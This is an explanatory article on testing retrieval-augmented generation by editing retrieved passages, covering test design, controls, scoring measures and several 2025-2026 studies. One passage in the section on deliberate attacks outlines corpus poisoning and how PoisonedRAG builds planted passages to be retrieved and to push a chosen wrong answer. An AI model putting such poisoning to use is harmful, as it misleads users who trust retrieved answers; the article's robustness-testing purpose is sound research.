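# Testing retrieval-augmented generation by removing, replacing and substituting retrieved text

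## Retrieval-augmented generation and why its context is edited

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives each question together with relevant passages from a document collection. Organisations use it to answer questions from manuals, policies and records that were not in the model's training data or have changed since. The model should take its answer from the passages, but it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether it does. Researchers therefore edit the passages by deleting a sentence, swapping in a different passage or changing a name, then ask the same question again and compare the two answers.

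Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system joined a search component to a text generator and searched Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Later systems mostly combine ready-made parts but follow much the same order of steps.

### From question to answer

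Some of the work happens before any question arrives. The system cuts its documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The retriever scores the chunks by their closeness to the question and returns the best *k* of them, often between one and ten. (Some retrievers rank by shared words instead of vectors.) The system then puts these top-*k* passages into a prompt with the question and an instruction, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer. In the notation of a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, slightly shortened, the two stages are

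C = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(dᵢ)) over all documents dᵢ

y = F(q, C, P)

where q is the question, E the embedding model, σ the similarity score, P the instruction, F the generator and y the answer. C is the context, the retrieved text in the prompt, and it is the thing that the tests edit.

### Two possible sources for one answer

Training also leaves many facts in the generator's parameters. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is whatever it can answer from these alone, with no passages in the prompt. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) describes the answer as the outcome of an arbitration between this memory and the context. The paper uses "arbitration" to describe the model's behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism inside it.

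When the document collection is clean, a model's memory and the retrieved text usually agree, so a correct answer does little to show which one the model used. A model that answers "Paris" with an encyclopedia article on France in its prompt may have read the article or ignored it. Lewis and colleagues (2020) found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Memory may not explain all of these correct answers, since a passage can contain clues without containing the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was right more often with no passages (83.7% of runs) than with clean retrieved ones (77.6%), though the two conditions used different instructions.

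Checking the answer against the passages also doesn't show whether the model used them. A passage can support an answer that the model took from memory, and the model can still cite that passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) set out to measure this mismatch in *Cited but Unused*.

### The paired test

A researcher can solve this problem by making the two sources disagree or by removing one of them. The researcher runs the question with context C and records the answer y, then runs the same question, model and instruction with an edited context C′ and records the new answer y′. The result is the comparison between y and y′. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) calls this metamorphic testing, a term borrowed from software engineering. The tester specifies how the two outputs should relate and doesn't need an answer key for either.

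Whether the answer should change depends on whether the edit changes the evidence. If the edit leaves the evidence intact, for example by adding an off-topic sentence or a few typing errors, the answer should keep its meaning (y ≈ y′). If the edit removes or alters the evidence, the answer should change to match the new text, or the model should abstain, meaning it declines to answer or reports that the context is insufficient. Kim and colleagues therefore count abstention as a failure after a harmless edit and as a pass after one that changes the evidence.

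A model can pass every test of stability by ignoring its context, and every test of responsiveness by changing its answer whenever anything in the prompt changes. The type of edit does not determine whether the answer should change. Kim and colleagues point out that garbled sentences are harmless noise when they make up 5% of a document but wipe out its content at 95%, so they use a second language model to check whether the evidence survived each edit.

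Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, were the first to study the two demands together, calling them controllability and robustness. They held that a model should use relevant context first, then its memory, then irrelevant context. One of their examples pairs a question about which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to with a passage in which "The Rolling Stones" replaces "Pink Floyd". By their ranking, the model should answer "The Rolling Stones". Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, take the same view because facts change and a system has to be able to take in new ones. They add that, when given an irrelevant passage, a model should still answer correctly if it knows the fact without context. If it does not know the fact, it should respond as it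 would have with no passage, ideally by reporting that it cannot answer.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) do not accept this ranking. In *RARE*, they call a system robust only if a model that knows the answer keeps giving that answer no matter what the retriever returns, including incorrect passages. By that standard, answering "The Rolling Stones" is a failure. Both positions seem reasonable for some uses. A changed figure in a company's travel policy is probably an update and a changed band name in an encyclopedia is probably an error, but the model often has only the text to judge by. The disagreement matters more for grading models than for finding out whether a model reads its context, because the substituted name in the answer is evidence of reading under either standard.

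The prompt's instructions further complicate grading. Li and colleagues want a model to fall back on memory when the context is irrelevant, but Fasolino's prompt instructs the model to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply that there is not enough information, so answering from memory would violate the prompt.

### One question under three edits

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), one of two datasets that recur in this work, contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. It also includes the sentences that the workers marked as supporting each answer. In the distractor setting, a model receives the two needed paragraphs shuffled among eight others. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

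Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues instead built *Natural Questions* from real queries to Google's search engine. They gave annotators a Wikipedia page for each query and asked them to mark a passage containing the answer and, where possible, a short answer within it. The public release has 307,373 training examples, and annotators found an answering passage for 49% of the questions.

A HotpotQA question shows what the edits do. It asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer, Malfunkshun, comes from combining two paragraphs. The one about Mother Love Bone includes the fact that its frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the album was due. The other, about the album *Return to Olympus*, attributes that album to Malfunkshun in its first sentence and identifies Wood as the band's lead singer in its second.

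One hypothetical reader relies on context and always gives the name that best fits the passages. A second relies on memory and happens to know about Andrew Wood. A third is cautious and answers only when the passages settle the question.

| Context | Relies on context | Relies on memory | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages intact | Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun |
| Opening sentence of the album passage removed | Another name from the text, perhaps Pearl Jam | Malfunkshun | Abstains |
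| Album passage replaced by one on the band Green River | Green River | Malfunkshun | Abstains |
| "Malfunkshun" changed to "Soundgarden" | Soundgarden | Malfunkshun | Soundgarden, perhaps with an objection |

The three readers are indistinguishable when both passages are intact. Substitution identifies the memory reader but barely separates the other two, because the altered passages still answer the question. A cautious reader that also remembers the true name might give the name in the passage and object to it. Abbas and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-14B do this in about a quarter of their records.

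Real models mix the behaviors in these columns, which makes it harder to infer from a deletion whether a model used the retrieved text. Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" both before and after the sentence is deleted. It may have used memory both times, or it may have read the answer in the sentence the first time and used memory only when the sentence was gone. The unchanged answer shows only that the model can produce it without the sentence. Substitution is less open to this objection because the edited passages still contain an answer, but the same doubt returns if the replacement is so implausible that the model rejects it.

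The result of a deletion test also depends on which sentence is deleted. HotpotQA's workers marked five sentences as support for this question, including the one that introduces Mother Love Bone as an American rock band from Seattle. A reader can answer the question without that sentence, so if a researcher deletes it and sees no change, the test doesn't show whether the model reads the text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that HotpotQA itself describes the choice of supporting facts as somewhat subjective.

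### Kinds of edit, and where they happen

In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) sort edits by operation and by unit. The operations on documents include removing, replacing, reordering and inserting text, and the unit may be a word, a sentence or a whole passage. The unit affects what a tester can measure. Removing a relevant passage predictably lowers ordinary search-quality scores, but if a tester changes one name inside a passage, it is unclear whether the passage still counts as relevant, because people judged the relevance of the unedited text.

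Different edits also test different things. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) remove a passage to see whether the system needs it, replace it with a related but unsupportive one to see whether the system is misled, and duplicate it to see whether repetition alone has an effect.

How to interpret a changed answer depends on the stage at which the text was edited. Some researchers edit the document store. Kim and colleagues alter the source documents and rebuild the index, much as an organisation might when it revises its files. This tests the whole system, but the edited text may never reach the prompt, and either the retriever or the generator may have caused a changed answer. In RAGStress, Yang, Ma and Du reduce that ambiguity by keeping clean and corrupted versions of every document, 182,546 in all, in a single index and using a filter to control which version the retriever may return in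 each test. The drawback is that in most of their conditions a corrupted document never competes with its clean version for retrieval. They compete only in the unfiltered condition, where corrupted versions outnumber clean ones twelve to one.

Other researchers edit the list of passages after the retriever returns it. Jain and Vedam change one of the top five passages, and Fasolino rewrites text in the top three before it enters the prompt. Retrieval is the same in the edited and unedited runs, so a systematic change in the answers comes from the generator. As Fasolino acknowledges, this method doesn't test whether the retriever would have selected the edited text. This limitation matters because the stage at which text is edited affects which faults appear. Kim and colleagues applied edits both before and after retrieval, with GPT-5-mini as the generator, and only 12% to 45% of all the faults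 they found, depending on the dataset, appeared at both stages.

Dropping the retriever gives researchers the tightest control, because they know exactly which evidence the model had. Zhou and colleagues give the model only the sentences labelled as support in HotpotQA, then delete some of them, replace them with other sentences from the same article, or blank out the names in them. This doesn't test whether the system would have found that evidence, or whether the model could have picked it out from distractors.

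### Edited questions and deliberate attacks

In a related kind of study, which answers a different question, researchers edit the query and leave the documents unchanged. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) took queries such as one about the dates of the Cannes film festival and made them more formal, wordier, vaguer or misspelt, while trying to preserve the meaning. A reworded query can lead the retriever to different passages, so the context may also change in ways the researchers did not choose. To separate the effects of rewording from those of changed context, Perçin and colleagues also tested the generators with no documents and with only the correct ones.

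The other kind is the attack. Tran and colleagues describe corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to push the system towards a particular wrong answer. One well-known method, PoisonedRAG, builds each planted passage from two parts, one optimised so that the retriever selects it and one written to produce the attacker's answer. Attack studies count how often the chosen answer appears and look for the worst case, whereas most of the edits in this section imitate ordinary faults, such as outdated figures, missing evidence or clutter. Fasolino's edits fall between the two kinds. They are presented as the work of an adversary, but Fasolino makes them with simple rules and a fixed table of replacements and does not search for wording that would fool the model. A model that withstands such edits might still be fooled by text that an attacker had optimised.

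## Controls and scoring for a test with edited context

Two answers to the same question can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. Many systems give slightly different answers to an identical prompt, and a strict scoring rule can count a reworded answer as a new one. The answers can also match because the edit failed to change anything. Researchers guard against these errors with control runs, a log of every edit and a scoring rule that they choose before seeing the results.

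### The procedure

1. Fix the set of questions and their correct answers, and count how many of the questions are distinct.
2. Run every question with its clean context. Record the answer, the full prompt and the random seed.
3. Edit the context and log each change, passage by passage.
4. Run the question again with the edited context and the same model, instruction and settings.
5. Run the clean prompt a second time, to measure how often the answer changes by chance.
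6. Ask the question with no context. This is the closed-book control.
7. Ask it with true passages about something else. This is the irrelevant-context control.
8. Compare the answers question by question and compute an interval for the average difference.

The log matters because an editing program often cannot make the edit the researcher requests. For example, a rule that changes numbers does nothing to a passage without numbers. The applied dose is therefore the number of passages the edit changed. Some questions drop out of the test. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tried to replace the correct answer in a passage with another of the same kind, and found a usable replacement for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. The editable questions were also easier. With clean context, exact-match scores on them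 were 22.6 points higher than on the rest in Natural Questions and 10.7 points higher in HotpotQA.

An edit can also leave traces of the old answer. Setiawan's program replaced every mention of the answer and then searched the passage for the original string, but a hand check of 200 edited passages still found flaws. In one passage, "National Broadcasting Company" had become "Pakistan Navy" but was still followed by "(NBC)". In 13% of the passages, the replacement made no sense. For example, one named a brewery instead of the Dutch Empire as the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. In another study, on tracing answers to their source, the check did not cover the passage titles.

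The closed-book control shows which questions the model can answer from memory. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models false passages about news events and split the results this way. GPT-5.1, told to use both the passage and its own knowledge, repeated the false answer for 33.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage and for 76.4% of the others. A single average would have hidden this difference. The split uses one closed-book answer per question, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

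Some definitions of robustness can be scored only if the model is also tested without retrieval. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, set a separate rule for questions the model cannot answer unaided. The model should answer these correctly when the passages are right and refuse otherwise. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 11 models and 1,891 samples, includes a "no-degradation rate" that compares answers with and without retrieval.

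The main prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, so the closed-book prompt, which has no passages, needs a different instruction. The irrelevant-context control keeps the main instruction and removes only the evidence. If a model answers correctly closed-book but abstains when the passages are irrelevant, it has the answer in memory but doesn't use it under the main instruction. The control is harder when the passages look relevant. Fasolino used passages on unrelated topics, whereas Setiawan used the retriever's highest-ranked passages that lacked the answer.

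### Checking an answer against the key

Exact match, the strictest measure, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring rules many later researchers adopted, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several accepted answers, the best score counts. Current versions, such as the one in *BOS Summary* (2026), also convert the text to lower case and collapse repeated spaces.

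Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or tokens:

P = shared tokens / tokens in the model's answer

R = shared tokens / tokens in the correct answer

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if there are no shared tokens

Wordy answers get lower F1 scores even when they are right. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Sweden". Answering "Sweden" scores 1.00, and answering "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 (or 0.50 under SQuAD's rule of ignoring "the"). On one benchmark of long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's average F1 ranged from 18.7% to 52.9% when only the answering prompt changed.

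F1 can also give a false answer too high a score. Setiawan changed the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997. A model that repeats the false date scores 0.67, because two of the date's three tokens match the true one.

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed for machine translation and image captions, compares meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. For a reference x with token vectors xᵢ and an answer y with token vectors yⱼ, all scaled to length one,

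R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In practice the scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale each score s to (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences.

BERTScore suits long answers that a model may reword, but it detects changed figures poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) tested how it ranks versions of financial text whose numbers had been changed by different amounts. Even in a simplified setting, BERTScore failed to rank the number closest to the original above the farthest in nearly 8% of cases.

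Many researchers now use a second language model as a judge to score the answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. Correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The judges scored numerical answers well and job titles less well.

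Simple matching can also misscore answers when the text has been edited. Fasolino at first counted an answer as correct if it contained a keyword, so "Madrid, not Paris" would count as correct for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The revised rule checks for abstention first and ignores a keyword that the answer denies.

### Measuring what the edit did

Correctness alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from the edited text. Four further measures do more of that work.

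The abstention rate is the share of responses in which the model declines to answer. Fasolino detects abstentions by searching the responses for seven phrases, such as "not enough information" and "unclear". Setiawan has the model fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", so abstentions don't have to be inferred from its wording.

The adoption rate is the share of answers that repeat a value introduced by the edit. Researchers count it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Fasolino's scheme can count an answer that quotes the false value and then declines as both adoption and abstention, but Lai and Huang give each response only one label. Researchers also use different denominators. Setiawan reports that 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to misleading passages repeated the false value, but this excludes abstentions. The model answered in only 896 of the 2,660 runs with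 misleading passages, so the adoption rate across all of them was about 19%.

The fooled rate is calculated over the questions a model answers correctly with clean context. It is the share of those questions that the model no longer answers correctly with edited context. The name is a little misleading, because a model that abstains after the edit also counts as fooled.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the memorisation ratio for cases in which a substitute replaces the original answer in the passage. Like the fooled rate, it covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit:

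M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

p_o is the share of answers that give the original value, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratios were higher on questions that resembled the training data.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 questions correctly with clean context. A researcher then replaces the answer in every passage with another value. The model now gives the original value for 20 questions, the substitute for 44 and neither for 16. Of those 16 responses, 10 are abstentions and 6 are other errors.

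| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled rate | (44 + 16) / 80 | 75% |
| Adoption rate | 44 / 80 | 55% |
| Abstention rate | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Memorisation ratio | 20 / (20 + 44) | 31% |

The memorisation ratio omits the 16 answers that match neither value. A model that gave the original answer 5 times, the substitute 11 times and some other answer 64 times would also have a ratio of 31%, although the edit disrupted its answers far more. Longpre and colleagues therefore also report the share of other answers.

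The invented model's score depends on which answers count as correct. Lai and Huang count only true answers, even when the instruction tells the model to prefer the passage. By that standard, the model fell from 80 correct answers to 20. Longpre and colleagues instead count answers that match the passage, which makes 44 of the 80 correct. Of the 64 answers that gave either the true value or the passage's, 69% gave the passage's. Setiawan accepts only abstention when the passage is false, so even a true answer from memory fails. Only 10 of the 80 answers pass under that rule.

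*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that favouring the context can increase errors, using results from AdaCAD, a method that strengthens the context's influence. On questions that the reader model could answer unaided, it gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong contexts with AdaCAD, compared with 20% for the same kind of model without it. Publishing the raw counts (here 20, 44, 10 and 6) lets others apply the standard that fits their use.

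### Intervals for paired answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two sets of scores question by question. Miller wrote about comparing two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two contexts. Let dᵢ be the score on question i with edited context minus the score with clean context, and let d̄ be the average over n questions. Then

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

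and the usual 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. Pairing normally narrows the interval, because a hard question tends to be hard in both runs and the shared difficulty cancels out.

When each outcome is a yes or a no, only the questions whose outcome changed between the two conditions affect the difference in rates. If b of n questions change in one direction and c in the other, the difference in percentage points is 100(b − c)/n. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if changes in both directions were equally likely. When Lai and Huang changed o4-mini's instruction and kept the same false passages, the model began adopting the false passages on 976 questions and stopped on 6, a rise of 53 percentage points over 1,825 questions.

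The fooled rate covers only questions that the model got right before the edit. On those questions a random change in the answer can only make the score worse, so even an edit with no effect would produce some "fooled" answers. Comparing the rate with the same rate computed from two clean runs accounts for this.

Forty questions asked ten times each provide less information than 400 different questions, so Miller advises averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error. Repeated sampling can also test consistency. Asking several questions about one passage causes a similar problem. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for the grouping.

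The standard formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*), nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, were also too narrow. Bowyer et al. recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single proportion and Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons. The Wilson interval for the invented fooled rate of 60 in 80 runs from 64.5% to 83.2%.

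### A baseline that was not clean

In September 2026 Fasolino published a revised study of tampered context after finding that the earlier version had no clean baseline. The system is a compressed (4-bit) copy of Llama 3.1 8B that answers from three passages on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Fasolino took passages from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and wrote ten more because FEVER's sentences were often too terse to support a full answer. Three rules corrupt the passages. An entity swap moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid, a number swap turns 13,000 miles into 3,000, and a negation turns "was the 44th President" into "was never the 44th President".

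The earlier program calculated the number of passages to corrupt, m, from a requested fraction p:

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

The brackets round down, and the maximum then raises any zero to one. A request for no corruption (p = 0) therefore corrupted one passage, as did a request to corrupt a third of the passages. In the runs meant to be clean, the model wrote that the context placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". Fourteen runs went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Fasolino had attributed the gap to random variation and a strict matching rule, but a reviewer thought the split was too lopsided for random variation and asked for a search for the cause.

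The new version has 1,911 generations. The program requested an edit in 1,323 of them, and the rest are 147 runs each with clean context, clean context a second time, no context and irrelevant context. The 49 questions include repeats, so Fasolino uses the 37 distinct questions as the unit for the intervals. The program checks that the prompts for the two clean runs are identical to the byte. Their answers matched word for word in 88.4% of pairs, and the number correct was nearly the same (115 and 114), so random variation could not have produced the earlier split of 14 to 1.

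In the log, when the program requested edits to all three passages, negations also reached all three in only 37% of cases, entity swaps in 29% and number swaps in 6%. Most of FEVER's sentences contain no number to swap. Because of these missed edits, Fasolino regrouped the runs by applied dose, the number of passages actually edited.

| Passages changed | Abstention | Adoption | Fooled rate (95% interval) | Runs |
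|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% (0.0–1.3) | 418 |
| 1 | 34.8% | 10.8% | 35.7% (25.0–47.6) | 511 |
| 2 | 46.0% | 23.5% | 54.0% (40.1–66.5) | 289 |
| 3 | 62.9% | 15.2% | 72.0% (51.5–92.0) | 105 |

The top row contains runs in which the rule found nothing to change, so the model saw clean passages. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, given what Bowyer and colleagues found about bootstrapping small samples, but the gap between 0.4% and 35.7% is far too large for this to undermine the contrast between the top row and the others.

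The steady rise from one passage to three is harder to interpret, because the rows contain different questions. A question can be in the bottom row only if all three of its passages have something to change. With clean passages, the model abstained in 31.3% of runs in the top row but only 12.2% of runs over the whole set of questions, so the questions in the top row differ from the set as a whole. The mix of rules also changes from row to row, and each extra edit adds a chance of changing the one passage that holds the answer.

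Adoption varied with the type of edit. The model repeated swapped names and swapped numbers in 15.2% of runs each, but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts only explicit negative words and would miss a denial phrased another way. Adoption of swapped numbers reached 100% when all three passages were changed, but only about nine runs tested this. Of the answers that adopted an edit, 57.6% also abstained, quoting the false value and then reporting that the context was insufficient, so abstention doesn't prove that the model rejected the false text.

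Fasolino withdraws four claims from the earlier version. The most basic concerned the supposed baseline. The second was that accuracy fell from 77.9% to 43.5%, but those figures came from separate sets of runs; within the same runs, the fall was from 69.4%. The third ranked entity swaps as the strongest attack and negations as the weakest. The new fooled rates keep that order (40.1% for entity swaps, 37.4% for number swaps and 26.6% for negations), but the interval for every pairwise difference includes zero, and the rules delivered unequal doses of corruption. The fourth was that unsupported answers became rarer under attack, falling from 28.9% to 12.2%. The measure counted every abstention as supported. It also compared each answer with the corrupted passages, so an answer that copied a falsehood looked well grounded.

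### The effect of the instruction

In Fasolino's study, the model scored higher closed-book (83.7%) than with retrieved passages (77.6%), largely because the prompt did not allow it to answer from memory when passages were supplied. It answered eight questions correctly without context but not with it, and in those cases the retriever had missed the needed passage. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. It abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages.

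The prompt rules out answers from memory, so these abstentions follow the instruction. Fasolino concludes that the context replaces the model's memory rather than competing with it. The irrelevant-context runs support this well, but for the corrupted passages it is an inference, because Fasolino never ran them under an instruction that allowed the model to use its memory.

Setiawan tested a 4-bit copy of the same model on a larger set of questions and found it similarly cautious. The prompt told the model to use only the provided context, and the response format let it abstain, but it got no advice on when to do so. When the evidence was missing, the model answered 3.0% of the Natural Questions items and 3.6% of the HotpotQA items. Those rates rose to 82.7% and 47.0% when one passage supported a false answer. The instruction usually stopped the model from answering without evidence but gave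 it little protection against false evidence.

Lai and Huang gave o4-mini the same false passages under different instructions, using 902 questions on recent events, most of which it could not answer from memory. It adopted the false answer 96.6% of the time when told to use only the passage, 82.3% when told to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed, and 69.0% when told to weigh the passage against its own knowledge. On older events, which it knew better, it adopted the false answer 33.9% of the time when told to use both sources, and 87.0% when told to check the passage's reliability but treat it as the main basis for the answer. The prompts differ in several phrases, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one phrase. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check.

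An adoption or fooled rate describes a model under a particular instruction. To separate the model's effect from the instruction's, a researcher has to run the same edited passages under at least two instructions, one of which lets the model use its memory.

Fasolino's figures also come from a small study, with one compressed model, one retriever, three passages per question and 37 distinct questions. No human checked the automatic scoring. The model already knew about most of the famous people and places in the questions, so the closed-book advantage may well disappear for private documents or recent events, where retrieval is most useful. The simple rules also sometimes left contradictions in the text, and the model might adopt falsehoods more often if they were more consistent.

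## Removing sentences and passages

Deleting text is the simplest edit and, unlike Fasolino's swaps, adds no false statements to the context. The meaning of the result depends on how much text was deleted and how well the model could have answered without it.

### How much text to remove

Removing one sentence tests whether the answer depends on the facts in that sentence. The rest of the passage stays, so the topic and most of the names remain and the prompt hardly gets shorter. But another sentence or the passage's title may repeat those facts.

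In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed even smaller pieces from the evidence for a claim. They used a parser to find words and phrases that a sentence can lose and stay grammatical, such as dates, adverbs and subordinate clauses. Human annotators judged whether the shortened evidence was still enough to judge the claim. The researchers then tested three fact-checking models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on the same evidence. The models detected missing evidence with 63% accuracy when a date was missing but only 21% when an adverb was. Those models are long out of date, but the human check is still needed to rule out harmless deletions. The researchers preferred deletion to replacement because a new word could itself change the prediction.

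Removing a whole passage simulates a retriever that missed it. This is a less precise edit because it removes all the passage's facts at once, shortens the prompt and moves the remaining passages closer together. Jain and Vedam acknowledge this, so they describe their results as sensitivity to an edit, not as the causal contribution of a passage.

A researcher can also remove every supporting passage and leave the distractors. The remaining text is on topic but doesn't contain the answer, so this edit tests whether the model detects that the evidence is missing. Removing the whole context gives the closed-book control.

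### Why an answer can survive a deletion

If deleting text doesn't change the answer, the model may have answered from memory, as in the Malfunkshun example. It may also have guessed, or another passage may support the same answer.

Guessing is more common than one might expect. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined correct answers that models gave when the context lacked enough information. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess correctly half the time. Others offered two options, such as which of the bands Chvrches and Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members. In other cases, the model had to combine the context with its memory. For example, one question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, and the context listed the actresses but not their roles.

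Overall, the models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of these successes, but when they excluded the questions that the same model could answer closed-book, many correct answers remained. A closed-book control therefore identifies only some of the answers that don't depend on the retrieved evidence. It misses lucky guesses and facts that the model recalls only when a passage prompts it.

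Some researchers measure how much less likely the original answer becomes when a passage is removed, which is called the leave-one-out score. It detects effects too small to change the answer, though a redundant passage can still score near zero.

### CUE-R: removing, replacing or duplicating one passage

Jain and Vedam tested edits to single passages in early 2026 with a framework called CUE-R. For each question, BM25, a formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the question, selects five passages. The model has to answer only from these passages. It also reports a confidence between 0 and 1 and lists the passages it relied on. CUE-R then changes one passage and runs the question again.

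The program first looks for a target passage that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as support. If there is none, it falls back to any passage the model reported using, then to the first retrieved passage marked as support, and finally to the top-ranked passage.

Jain and Vedam's main experiment tested Qwen-3 8B on 200 HotpotQA questions. They repeated it on 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.2 and on 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Both datasets contain multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer after normalisation or had a token F1 of at least 0.8.

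| Context | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.585 | 0.690 | 0.540 |
| Target removed | 0.285 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| Target replaced | 0.270 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Target duplicated | 0.585 | 0.670 | 0.510 |

Removing one well-chosen passage of the five lowered Qwen's score on HotpotQA by 30 percentage points (95% interval 22.5 to 37.5) and GPT-5.2's by 21 points (12 to 31). In a separate control, Qwen scored 0.580 with retrieval and 0.220 with no passages. That is a drop of 36 points, so removing the one passage lowered Qwen's score nearly as much as removing all five.

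But the two losses aren't strictly comparable. When Qwen had no passages, it was instructed to answer from its own knowledge, which the main prompt rules out. It might have scored below 0.220 under the main prompt. GPT-5.2 wasn't tested without passages, so the 48% of questions it still answered correctly after removal could reflect memory, the four remaining passages or guesses. Its smaller drop doesn't show that it uses its context less or handles missing text better.

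The choice of target also makes the drop larger. The program preferentially removes passages that the model named and the dataset marks as relevant, which are likely to matter. Removing one of the five at random would probably cause a much smaller drop. Because each model's report helps determine which passage is removed, the two models may have lost different passages for the same question. A model can also name a passage that it didn't use, as Abbas and colleagues found with citations.

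Replacing the target with a related passage that lacked the answer lowered correctness about as much as deleting it. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the difference was three questions out of 200. Jain and Vedam then varied the replacement on about 99 questions, using a random passage, the one most similar to the question, or the one most similar to the target. Correctness was 0.354 with all three. They compared this with the original score of 0.585, but that score came from the full 200 questions. The test is also too small to rule out a modest difference between the replacements.

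Duplicating the target left Qwen's correctness exactly where it was. The paper nevertheless argues that duplication isn't neutral, on the strength of a measure called trace divergence:

D = 0.5 × J + 0.3 × (1 if the answers differ, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × |c − c′|

J = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

E is the set of passages that the model reported using before the edit, and c is its confidence rating. E′ and c′ are the same measures after the edit. D was 0.074 after duplication, 0.632 after removal and 0.637 after replacement.

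The 0.074 is weaker evidence than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. D can't be negative, so any random variation between runs raises it, and the paper gives no baseline value of D for two runs with the same clean context. In a check on 60 questions, D ranged from 0.045 with the copy at the end of the context to 0.086 with the copy at the front. The copy's position may explain this difference, but judging that also requires the baseline.

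The high values after removal are partly due to how they are calculated, since a model can't report using a passage that is no longer there. If it first names two passages, and still names the other after one is removed, J is 0.5 and D is 0.25 even if its answer and confidence stay the same.

Grounding, another of CUE-R's measures, is the share of the passages the model names whose titles match those of the dataset's supporting articles. For Qwen, it fell from 0.823 to 0.392 after removal and to 0.353 after replacement, and was 0.845 after duplication. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 0.878 to 0.575 after removal and to 0.533 after replacement, and was almost unchanged at 0.880 after duplication. The paper states that this measure is a proxy. It relies on what the model reports, and a matching title doesn't show that the model used the right sentence. Removal also takes away one of the few passages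 that could have counted toward the score.

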